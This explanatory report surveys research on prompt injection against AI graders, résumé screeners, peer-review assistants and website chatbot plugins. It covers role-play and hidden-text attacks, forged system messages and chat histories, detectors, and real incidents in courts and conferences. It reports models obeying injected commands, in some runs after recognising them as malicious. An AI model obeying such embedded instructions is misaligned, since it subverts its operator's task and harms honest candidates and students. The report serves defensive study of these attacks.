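The grading system returned only numbers, so if an answer gets 1 out of 3 before and after the attack, the score doesn't show whether the grader recognised the attack, overlooked it, or considered it and kept the mark. Each of these calls for a different change. A short scale makes this worse, because an attack that almost persuades the grader gets the same score as one that has no effect. Li and colleagues found that the automated texts were weaker and less consistent than the handwritten ones. They also developed the texts against Gemini 3 Flash, which may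 have made them less suitable for the other graders.

This finding applies to systems that return only a score. A student who can request feedback before the deadline, as Smart Grade AI allows, would have the kind of information the automated attacker lacked.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Wanjura and colleagues concluded that frontier models largely resist simple injections, whereas Li and colleagues concluded that grading systems remain highly vulnerable. Part of this conflict comes from their different measures, since the first study's 2.6 percentage points is an average gain and the second's 56.9% is a share of answers. If 57% of essays each gained half a mark out of 10 and the rest were unchanged, the average gain would be only 2.9 percentage points.

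That can't be the full explanation, because some of the gains Li and colleagues measured were very large. Differences between the models tested account for much of the rest. The Wharton average covers three companies' leading models, while Li and colleagues tested two small open models, two lighter commercial ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sits below the Opus models in Anthropic's range. Where the studies can be compared, they mostly agree. Both found a Claude model the most resistant to commands and a Gemini model more susceptible, and the gain on the small model in the Wharton study was nearly 20 points.

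The effect also depends on the kind of attack. Wanjura and colleagues tested two simple commands and warned that more sophisticated attacks might have a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have appeared nearly immune if tested only with commands, but unsafe for grading if tested only with fake examples.

Document length is a less convincing explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable in research papers than in short exam answers, where a command takes up a larger share of the text and might be expected to have more influence. Length may affect models differently, and neither study varied it while keeping the type of document the same.

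Finally, some of the 56.9% must be due to chance. If a model gave a different mark in a fifth of regradings, and half of those changes were upwards, a harmless sentence would "succeed" 10% of the time. Li and colleagues graded each answer five times and averaged the results, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this problem. Claude's results suggest the problem is modest, at least for that grader. Attacks that barely affected its marks succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time, so chance can hardly explain a rate of 72%. Other models may vary more. Random rises and falls tend to cancel out in the average improvement, and statistical tests of that average also found real effects in most cases.

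By December 2026, newer models from the same companies had superseded every commercial model in both studies: Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o mini. The results therefore don't show how the best current models would do. They may still apply to plugins in use, since an operator who chose a cheap model a year or two ago has no strong reason to replace it while its scores look normal.

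### Very high success rates and what they depend on

Two other studies of grading found that role-play, such as telling the model to act as a lenient marker, was especially effective.

In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 attack methods on six models that grade program code. They chose incorrect solutions from about 25,000 student submissions and had the models mark them out of 100. Role-play, one of these methods, succeeded in about 88% of attempts on average, ranging from 58.2% with a small Gemma 3 model to 97.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini. It raised the mark by an average of about 51 points.

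Most of the other methods did far less. Averaged over all methods, success rates ranged from 24% for Gemma to 66% for Llama 3.1, and no model's average gain reached 5 points. One method, which made factual-sounding claims such as that the program had passed all its tests, lowered Llama 3.2's marks by about 24 points. A student who picked a method at random would therefore do much worse than the headline figure, but students can share methods that work.

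Sahoo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the mark exceeded the correct one by more than 15%, which excludes most small random rises. But they based the correct mark on the rubric, not on the model's mark for the clean version. A model that overmarks bad code even without an injection could therefore inflate the success rate.

*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had to judge answers as correct or incorrect, and an attack counted as successful if the response contained the verdict the attacker wanted. Role-play attacks succeeded in 38% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. An automatically optimised string of 20 tokens, which need not make sense to a reader, succeeded in 15% to 28%.

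In this study, role-play succeeded at most 8% of the time with the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, but between 53% and 81% of the time with the version given extra training to follow instructions. With a larger trained model from the same family, it succeeded at least 98% of the time on every dataset. These results help explain why the attack works. The training that makes a model useful for grading to a rubric also makes it more likely to play a role that a student assigns to it, unless the developer trains it to distinguish the rubric from the student's instructions.

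But these rates were measured with more access than an ordinary student has. Li, Zhou and colleagues could add the role-play text to the end of the grading prompt, after the operator's own material, while a student controls only the answer. In a test on one dataset, the text succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the prompt and between 15% and 30% of the time when it was attached to the student's answer.

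### When candidates compete for places

Hiring systems often rank candidates instead of giving each one a score. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten résumés for a job in IT support. They tested two short injections that added no qualifications. One only praised the candidate, and the other told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

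In one version of the experiment, all ten candidates had five years of relevant experience. In the other, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows how many places a candidate gained on average when nobody else used an injection.

| Who injects | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o mini, praise | GPT-4o mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
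| A more experienced candidate in a mixed group | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A less experienced candidate in a mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

If ten equal candidates are ranked in random order, each has an average position of 5.5, so an injection can raise a candidate by at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, both injections came close to that limit, which means they put the candidate first or nearly first most of the time.

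In the mixed group, a model that ranked candidates by experience would put the less experienced ones in places 6 to 10, with an average of 8. They could gain only two places on average without overtaking anyone more experienced, so an average gain of 6.5 places means the command usually moved a candidate above most of those with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones, which describes the results for praise better than it describes DeepSeek's response to the command.

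The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same trick. With DeepSeek, among equal candidates, both the gain and the share of candidates who moved up fell steadily, and the share approached zero once about eight of the ten used an injection. The same happened to GPT-4o mini with the command. This is partly arithmetic, because each place one candidate gains in a ranking is a place another loses. If all ten candidates inject, their average gain must be zero.

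This protection does not apply to a pass mark. If 30 students hide the same command in their essays and the model adds a mark to each, all 30 benefit, because no student's mark depends on another's. The same would apply to a recruiter who interviews everyone scoring above 80. Even in a ranking, widespread cheating is unfair to honest candidates, who fall behind.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to the attacker because the invented résumés shared a template and differed only in details related to experience. A sentence of praise could therefore break a tie between otherwise equal candidates. Real résumés differ in many ways, which gives a model more information for ranking them. But real applicants who hide text mostly hide lists of skills, which might influence a ranking more than empty praise does. Baxi and colleagues tested one job and two short texts, with no human review.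 They recommend reading their results as evidence about when rankings are vulnerable, not as an estimate of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### Reviews of research papers

Academic reviewers sometimes ask a chatbot to review a manuscript. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an author hides instructions in the manuscript. They used papers submitted to two major AI conferences before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 5,600 trials, the hidden instructions succeeded 78% of the time with ChatGPT and 86% of the time with Gemini.

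These overall rates cover injections with several aims, some unrelated to scores. In one condition, the hidden text told the model to refuse to write a review, which a conference could use to catch reviewers who rely on chatbots. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) gives separate results for each aim. Instructions to write a favourable review succeeded 93% of the time with ChatGPT and 86% with Gemini.

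The team later published a larger version of the study in *Scientometrics*. According to Search Engine Journal, it covered 42,000 outputs from 100 papers, with the injected text in three positions and each test run five times. Instructions to be favourable worked more than 98% of the time with both chatbots.

A favourable review is weak evidence of manipulation because chatbots tend to write favourable reviews anyway. The instructions to be harsh are a better test because chatbots rarely write harsh reviews unprompted. In the earlier version, these instructions succeeded 53% of the time with ChatGPT and 79% with Gemini. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Gemini's harsh reviews averaged about zero, whereas human reviews of rejected papers averaged about 0.8. No author would want a harsh review, but the result shows that hidden text could change the verdict.

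Numerical ratings moved much less in another study. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added a widely known command asking for a positive review with no negatives to 1,441 papers. The average rating rose by about 0.35, from roughly 6.9 to 7.2. The model raised nearly the same topics as strengths and weaknesses, and repeating the command made little difference.

The wording of the hidden text probably explains some of the gap. Torrielli's team disguised their instructions as internal notes or as system settings with priority levels, far more elaborate than a one-line command. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared different wordings and found that wording was the factor that mattered most. With Gemini 3 Flash and papers from one conference, the strongest wording almost completely determined the outcome, while weaker ones had much less effect. Several models gave inflated scores and made fewer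 criticisms, but the GPT-5 family was much more resistant.

Results differ on where injected text works best. Torrielli found that instructions at the beginning of a paper succeeded more often than instructions at the end, by 14 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. In the Wharton experiment, Gemini 3 Pro was also vulnerable to text at the beginning but not at the end, while GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. An operator who tests a plugin with a command on the last line of an essay could therefore conclude that it is safe even though the same command would work on the first line.

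An author may be able to raise a paper's score without injecting a command. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded paper abstracts to appeal to AI reviewers without changing the scientific content. On a ten-point scale, the strongest version of this method raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded for about 38% of papers, and for more than half of those the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejecting. Rewording the abstract of a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost about $1.

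The text is visible and gives the model no instructions, so this isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, but it is a useful comparison. The gains are several times the 0.26 points that hidden commands added on average for the frontier models in the Wharton study, although the models and documents were different. A model that ignored every hidden command could still give a paper a higher score because its author had rewritten the abstract to raise the score.

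## How often do people try this on real systems?

On one recruitment platform, about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text that seemed intended to influence software, and about one in 1,400 contained a hidden command. These figures come from the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues, the first large count of injection attempts in a real application. The study covers only job applications, so the rate among student essays could be quite different, and it doesn't show how many attempts worked.

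### Two hundred thousand résumés

The platform, hireEZ, supplied 196,682 résumés after removing personal details. Of these, 83,277 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications, and go back to July 2019. That is more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so the second set also shows what applicants hid before language models became common in hiring.

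The researchers couldn't read this many résumés themselves, so they built two detectors. Both start by looking for text that software can extract but a person can't see on the page. The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, applies cheap rules to every résumé and uses a language model only on what the rules pick out:

1. For each piece of text in the PDF, the software checks four visual properties. It marks the text as suspicious if the font is smaller than 4 points, if the colour is very close to the background, if the area looks almost uniform once drawn, or if ink covers less than 1.5% of it.
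2. If nothing in the résumé is suspicious, the résumé counts as clean. About 98% of résumés stop here.
3. For the rest, the software sends the suspicious excerpts to GPT-5, which judges whether each one is an attempt to manipulate AI screening or an accident of formatting.
4. If GPT-5 judges any excerpt to be an attempt, the software flags the résumé.

The second, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model looks for extracted text that doesn't appear in the image, then judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because the tool doesn't rely on a list of hiding methods, it could catch one that nobody has written a rule for. On long documents, though, the model sometimes reported visible text as hidden.

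The cascade took 1.35 seconds per résumé and cost about a hundredth of a cent, while the page comparison took almost 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents. For the full collection, that comes to about $20 for the cascade and about $2,700 for the page comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the cascade for their main count, which flagged 2,030 résumés, with 993 in the newer set (1.19% of that set) and 1,037 in the older one (0.91%).

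### How far to trust the 1%

To find out how often the detectors were right, the researchers ran both on the newer set and checked some of the results by hand. They left out about a quarter of the résumés, mainly because the page comparison timed out. The results below cover the remaining 62,029.

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts among those checked |
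|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the page comparison | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. The cascade flagged 793 résumés. If all 517 in the first row were real, along with 60% of the 276 in the second, about 683 of its flags were correct, which gives a precision of 86.1%. The same calculation for the page comparison gives 558 correct flags out of 602, or 92.7%. The cascade's false alarms were mostly harmless design features, such as decorative text in the background colour or fragments of a watermark.

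The 1% is too high because it includes false alarms. Nobody checked the older résumés by hand, but if the cascade was as precise on them as on the ones that were checked, about 1,750 of its 2,030 flags were correct, and the rate falls to 0.89%.

Correcting for the errors that Zhang and colleagues found in their hand-checked comparison would lower their estimate. The cascade missed 41 real attempts that the other detector caught, but it also raised about 110 false alarms. The researchers call their figure a conservative lower bound because missed cases make it too low, but it is a lower bound only if there were many more attempts that neither detector caught.

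The two detectors may have missed some injections. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but if 3% of the unflagged résumés contained an injection, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The audit is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. Among 61,151 résumés, that would be about 1,800 undetected attempts, more than twice as many as the two detectors found together. The true rate of attempts in this group could be anywhere from about 1.2% to about 4%.

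### Commands are much rarer

Of the flagged résumés, only 9.5% in the newer set and 4.3% in the older one contained a command, and the rest contained data injection. The number of résumés with commands is therefore roughly:

> Newer set: 9.5% of 993 ≈ 94
>
> Older set: 4.3% of 1,037 ≈ 45
>
> Together: 139 out of 196,682 ≈ 0.07%

This figure is approximate because a language model sorted the commands from the false evidence. Duke University's press release, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), reported that at least 1% of résumés contained hidden instructions. That percentage is about fifteen times too high if "instructions" means commands to a model.

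The commands were also unsophisticated. About 28% were simple demands, such as an instruction to hire the applicant, and about 60% combined several well-known tricks. Zhang and colleagues found none of the machine-optimised strings that researchers have used against grading models in the laboratory. Applicants from many professions hid text. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, but they hid text at close to the average rate.

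Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

### A rise in 2024 and a fall in 2025

In the older set, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer set, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025.

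The 2019 cases can't have been aimed at ChatGPT. Applicants were already hiding skills and job requirements in their résumés to get past keyword searches, and more than half of the 2024 rate may just be this older habit continuing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the data aren't enough to test either.

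Kingery reports that the estimated number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, and describes the trend as accelerating. The number grew because the platform was handling far more résumés, even though the share with hidden text was falling. If that share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. An operator who has to review flagged files needs to know the number, but the share is a better guide to whether applicants have become more likely to cheat.

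Commands made up a larger share of the hidden text in the newer set, which is one sign of a shift towards them. However, the two sets come from different products, so the difference may have nothing to do with time.

### Did anyone get an interview because of it?

The study doesn't show whether the hidden text helped applicants. The résumés came without any record of what happened to the people who sent them, and the researchers chose not to test the text on working screening systems because doing so might have harmed real candidates. Neil Gong, another of the researchers, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study didn't measure this. People make the final screening decisions at hireEZ, so a score raised by hidden text would not have led directly to a job.

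The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives anecdotes about job applicants who hid prompts in their résumés. A psychology graduate got one interview from about 60 applications before adding hidden prompts, and six from about 30 afterwards. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but she sent the two versions at different times and to different employers. A reporter looking for people who have used the trick is also more likely to hear from those who think it worked. Another applicant got five interview invitations within days, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the prompt. A third got a phone call from an amused recruiter but no job.

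Other companies' counts vary. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes about 300 million applications a year, told the newspaper that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, close to the hireEZ figure. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, reported hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI. It told The Independent that the 10% applied to one new system and that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits. ManpowerGroup's figure is for hidden text, which Li also found in ordinary documents.

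### Why a rare attack is hard to catch

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose guard models on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which contained a confirmed injection. They reported each model's precision (the share of flagged résumés that contained an injection) and recall (the share of injections it caught). These figures determine how many résumés each model flagged.

| Guard model | Injections caught | Precision | Total flags |
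|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 of 100 | 58.3% | 12 |
| PromptGuard | 5 of 100 | 45.5% | 11 |
| DataSentinel | 87 of 100 | 0.9% | About 9,700 |

DataSentinel achieved a recall of 87% by flagging almost every résumé. A recruiter would have had to open about 9,700 of the 10,000 files to find 87 of the 100 manipulated ones. DataSentinel also flagged a larger share of the honest résumés than of the manipulated ones.

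Even with a much better detector, most flags can be wrong when the target is rare. Suppose a tool catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of honest résumés. Out of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contain injections, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99. Commands appear in only about 7 of every 10,000 résumés, so an operator looking only for those would get about 100 false alarms for 6 correct flags. The researchers' own cascade did better because it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 500 honest résumés.

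The other two tools raised few false alarms but missed nearly everything, because they were built to recognise commands. If about one in ten of the 100 test cases contained a command, as in the newer set as a whole, PromptArmor's seven catches could have been most of those cases.

The test was somewhat unfair to these tools because the researchers chose the 100 cases from résumés that both of their own detectors had flagged. This left out any injections that their detectors would miss but another tool might find. The omission matters little for DataSentinel, whose main problem was with honest résumés.

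### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions to AI tools, mostly asking for a good review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

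A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended the hidden text as a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to give papers to a chatbot, so on this view the text is a trap that can affect only reviewers who break the rules.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts and examined the wording to test the defence that the prompts were traps for reviewers who use chatbots. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin argues that a real trap would be neutral or would produce something obviously wrong, such as a review of a different paper, but all 18 prompts would have helped the authors.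 A positive review would also make a poor trap, because it would give the reviewer no reason to suspect anything and the authors no way to tell that a chatbot had written it.

Murray found a neutral trap in one preprint, a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to include a certain phrase and change nothing else. An author who only wanted to catch rule-breakers could have done the same. Still, Lin does not accuse all 18 teams of calculated fraud. Several of the prompts were word-for-word copies, which suggests that authors passed them around, perhaps without much thought. Lin classes the use of these prompts as a questionable research practice, a category below outright misconduct.

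ICML's organisers were stricter. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they called hiding a prompt to get a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though their reviewers were not allowed to use language models. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one. They considered it acceptable to hide prompts that only detect AI use.

The number of papers found doesn't measure how often authors hide prompts. Lin searched public preprints for known phrases, so the search would have missed unfamiliar wording. It would also have missed any prompts that authors included in the version they sent to reviewers but removed before posting the paper publicly. Similar searches of four other preprint servers found nothing. Murray later scanned all 3,257 available papers that ICML had accepted in 2025 and found no hidden prompts, although the organisers had reported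 some among the accepted papers. Authors may have removed them before the scan.

Nobody has shown that any of these prompts changed a review. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. But Torrielli and colleagues found that similar instructions often produced favourable reviews in the laboratory.

### Organisers set the same trap

The best evidence that hidden text changes what models write in real use comes from conference organisers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 hid text in every submitted paper instructing any language model that reviewed it to include two particular phrases. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever use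 both by accident.

The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers checked each case by hand and rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. In tests before the deadline, most leading models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

This proves that text hidden in a PDF can reach a model through a reviewer's ordinary workflow and affect the finished review. It also shows that the Waseda professor was right about reviewers breaking the rules, since hundreds did so. But asking a model to add two phrases is a much smaller request than asking it to change a verdict. It doesn't conflict with reviewing the paper, so the model has less reason to refuse. The success rate in real use can't be calculated from the 795 reviews, because nobody knows how many reviewers removed the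 phrases or used a model that ignored the instruction.

Traps like this make it harder to tell who is cheating. The organisers of another large AI conference, NeurIPS 2026, also hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), reviewer Sören Auer found a hidden instruction after converting a paper to Word and initially rejected the paper, assuming its authors had put it there. He changed his mind when he found hidden instructions in a second paper. An operator who finds a hidden instruction in a document should therefore check who else handled the file before punishing its author.

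### A filing in a Connecticut court

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion with hidden text in tiny white type. He used it to instruct any AI model reading the document to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling by the court's clerk as a mistake. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper. On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon.

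Elliott said he was auditing the court to find out whether AI was reading his filings, and that the later messages were jokes. The judge didn't believe the first explanation, and on 6 August he took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office, but the lawsuit can continue. He objected that pale grey text could still survive on paper that the court later scans, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*.

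The hidden text had no effect on any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length, including the judge's statement that "the wrong lies in the attempt." The judge compared the hidden text to a secret message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. He also pointed out that it could have misled any reader who used AI, including the opposing lawyers.

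The hidden instructions might not have worked on them either. 404 Media, the news site that reported the case in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. According to The Insider, ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, it answered that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they were a reason to doubt his good faith. This was a single test, and ChatGPT might have rejected the motion even without the hidden instructions.

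In a Brazilian case two months earlier, the hidden text targeted a court that did use AI. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes how two lawyers hid an instruction telling the court's AI to go easy on their filing. The labour courts' system, Galileu, detected the text and blocked it before the model processed the document. The court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000. The later attempt failed because no model was reading the text.

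### What happens when models read real attempts

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected text from real attempts and tested it on a range of models. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, so most of the text was copied, as were the hidden prompts in preprints. Some site owners wanted to protect their content or expose bots, and about 1,500 of the injections were meant to improve someone's reputation.

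The researchers then picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. When the models received plain text, they followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on average, and small models did so in 8%. When they received the page's code or a structured snapshot of the page, the rate was 1.1%. The code and the snapshot can show that a passage is hidden, but converting the page to plain text removes that clue, as does extracting the text of an essay.

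These rates are far below most of those in the grading experiments. Many of the injections asked for something that had little to do with summarising a page, such as a list of random numbers. A request for a higher mark fits a grading task much better, so a grading model might follow it more often. The web study also counted only complete departures from the task, so it would have missed a summary that was slightly more favourable to the page's owner.

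Commercial models pointed out the injected text in about a quarter of runs, and small models did so in about 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

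## Which faults in a plugin's own code make the attack easier?

A developer can weaken a model's resistance to injection by giving a stranger's text the wrong message role or by accepting data from a browser without checking it. The best evidence on these faults comes from customer-service chatbots on websites, which resemble document-scoring plugins but face a different kind of attacker.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. They searched a public web archive for traces of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Most belonged to small organisations, but local governments, universities and airports used them too. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and found a chatbot that answered on only 125. On 13 sites, the chatbot had failed because the owner had used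 up their OpenAI quota. Many owners evidently don't maintain their chatbots closely, so the plugin's default settings matter a lot.

The plugins follow two designs. In the seven made for WordPress, a widely used system for building websites, the site's own server calls the model provider with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. In the other ten, the site sends each message to the plugin's vendor, which calls the provider and charges the site's owner. The vendor can fix a fault for all its customers at once, but an owner usually can't see what the vendor sent to the model. Owners who use their own key can look this up in the provider's logs. Moodle's AI functions are closer to the WordPress design, since a component of the site connects to the outside AI service.

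In 2023, "AI plugin" usually meant an outside service that a model could call, for example to search for flights. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) studied 268 such plugins for ChatGPT. Each came with a description in ordinary English, which ChatGPT used to decide when to call the plugin and what data to send. The paper describes how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, and identifies plugins with the potential for many of these attacks, though the cause may have been carelessness rather than malice. OpenAI has since turned the plugins into Actions, which have a similar structure and are part of GPTs, its customised versions of ChatGPT. The untrusted party in that system was the plugin's developer, but in document scoring it is the person who wrote the document, because the operator has chosen the plugin.

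### A chat history that the visitor can rewrite

A language model retains nothing between calls, so a chatbot has to send it the whole conversation each time. Some of the 17 plugins keep the conversation on a server. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 websites, leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with every new message. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight checked whether the returned history was genuine. A visitor who knew how to edit a web request could add replies that the chatbot had never given. With seven of the plugins, the visitor could also add system messages.

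This gets around the instruction hierarchy, the training that teaches models to give system messages priority over user messages. Because the attacker's text is labelled as the operator's, a model that follows the hierarchy will give that text priority.

The researchers tested this on 300 live chatbots, all using the most popular plugin, by trying to extract their system prompts. A plain request worked on 1% of the chatbots, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. In all, the researchers obtained prompts from 219 chatbots. They couldn't see the real prompts, so they counted any answer with at least three sentences that read like a chatbot's instructions as a success. The model could have made up a few of these answers.

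Developers can fix this without any advance in AI, either by storing the history on the plugin's server or by attaching a digital signature to each message so that the server can detect forgeries.

### When strangers' text gets the operator's label

Fifteen of the plugins can copy text from the website's pages so that the chatbot can answer questions about them. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, the plugins copied customer reviews along with the owner's text. Many plugins copy the pages again at intervals, so an injection in a new review could reach the chatbot later and affect any customer whose question brings up that page.

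To find out how many shops were already exposed, the researchers randomly chose 100 that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting any text, the researchers asked the chatbots of those 36 shops about particular reviews, such as why a named customer had complained. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the review, which is 13% of all the shops sampled and 36% of those with visible reviews. The true figure may be higher, because each chatbot was asked at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The answers show that text written by strangers reached the chatbots, but they don't show that anyone had attacked them.

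Plugins should give such text the tool role, which carries the least authority, but only one of the fifteen did. Seven gave it the system role, four presented it as the chatbot's own words, and three presented it as the user's. For most of the plugins that go through a vendor, the researchers had to ask the chatbot which role the text had, so those classifications are less certain than the ones they read from OpenAI's logs.

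Most of the plugins also kept poor records. None of the eight with forgeable histories showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard, and only two plugins showed the text they had copied from the site. An owner investigating a strange answer would typically see an innocent question and the answer, but not the review that caused it. A lecturer investigating a suspicious mark would have the same problem if the plugin saved the uploaded file and the score but not the extracted text it sent to the model.

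At least one scoring plugin has an option that mixes instructions with untrusted content. Moodle's *AI Text*, a quiz question type, sends a student's written answer to a model with the teacher's prompt and an optional marking scheme. A wiki page, *Expert prompt mode (slugs)*, describes a mode in which the teacher writes the full prompt with a placeholder, which the plugin replaces with whatever the student typed. The instructions and the answer then share the same message role, so the model can't use the role to tell them apart. In the page's example, only quotation marks separate the answer from the teacher's sentence around it, and a student can include quotation marks in the answer.

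Smaller pieces of text can cause the same problem. According to CyberInsider, a researcher at the security firm ERNW found in October 2025 that Firefox's AI summaries put a web page's title into the prompt beside the browser's instructions. A website's owner chooses its titles, so a title could contain an injection. Mozilla has since added protections. A scoring plugin should treat the file name and document title as untrusted, like the essay, because the student chooses them too.

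### How much the role matters

To measure the effect of these faults, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running each combination of settings ten times. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the chatbot write program code, a task unrelated to bottles that the shop would have to pay for. The researchers report that such unauthorised tasks succeeded in 25–100% of cases when the plugin let the attacker use a role other than the user role, and in 0–25% when it did not.

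In another experiment, the shop's chatbot had a tool that notified staff in one chat channel whenever a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot send a suspicious web address to a channel the whole company could see.

The researchers also varied the system prompt. The weakest version gave the chatbot its job but set no strict limits, the second also prohibited unrelated tasks, and the third named coding as one of those tasks. They based the first two on prompts extracted from live websites, where both were common. The table gives the average success rates for OpenAI's five models, the only ones that accept extra system messages during a conversation.

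| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged chatbot reply | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Weak | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write code | Prohibits unrelated tasks | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Write code | Also names coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Weak | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Prohibits unrelated tasks | 40% | 34% | 0% |
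| Misuse the notification tool | Also names coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With the strictest prompt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the code in all ten runs after a forged system message, o4-mini did so twice, and the other three never did. An operator who uses one model could therefore see a rate near 0% or near 100%, and would seldom see the 24% in the table.

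Correct roles did not protect every model. All three Google Gemini models misused the notification tool every time, even when the attacker could send only ordinary user messages. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so these rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The comparison between roles is more useful, because each model served as its own control.

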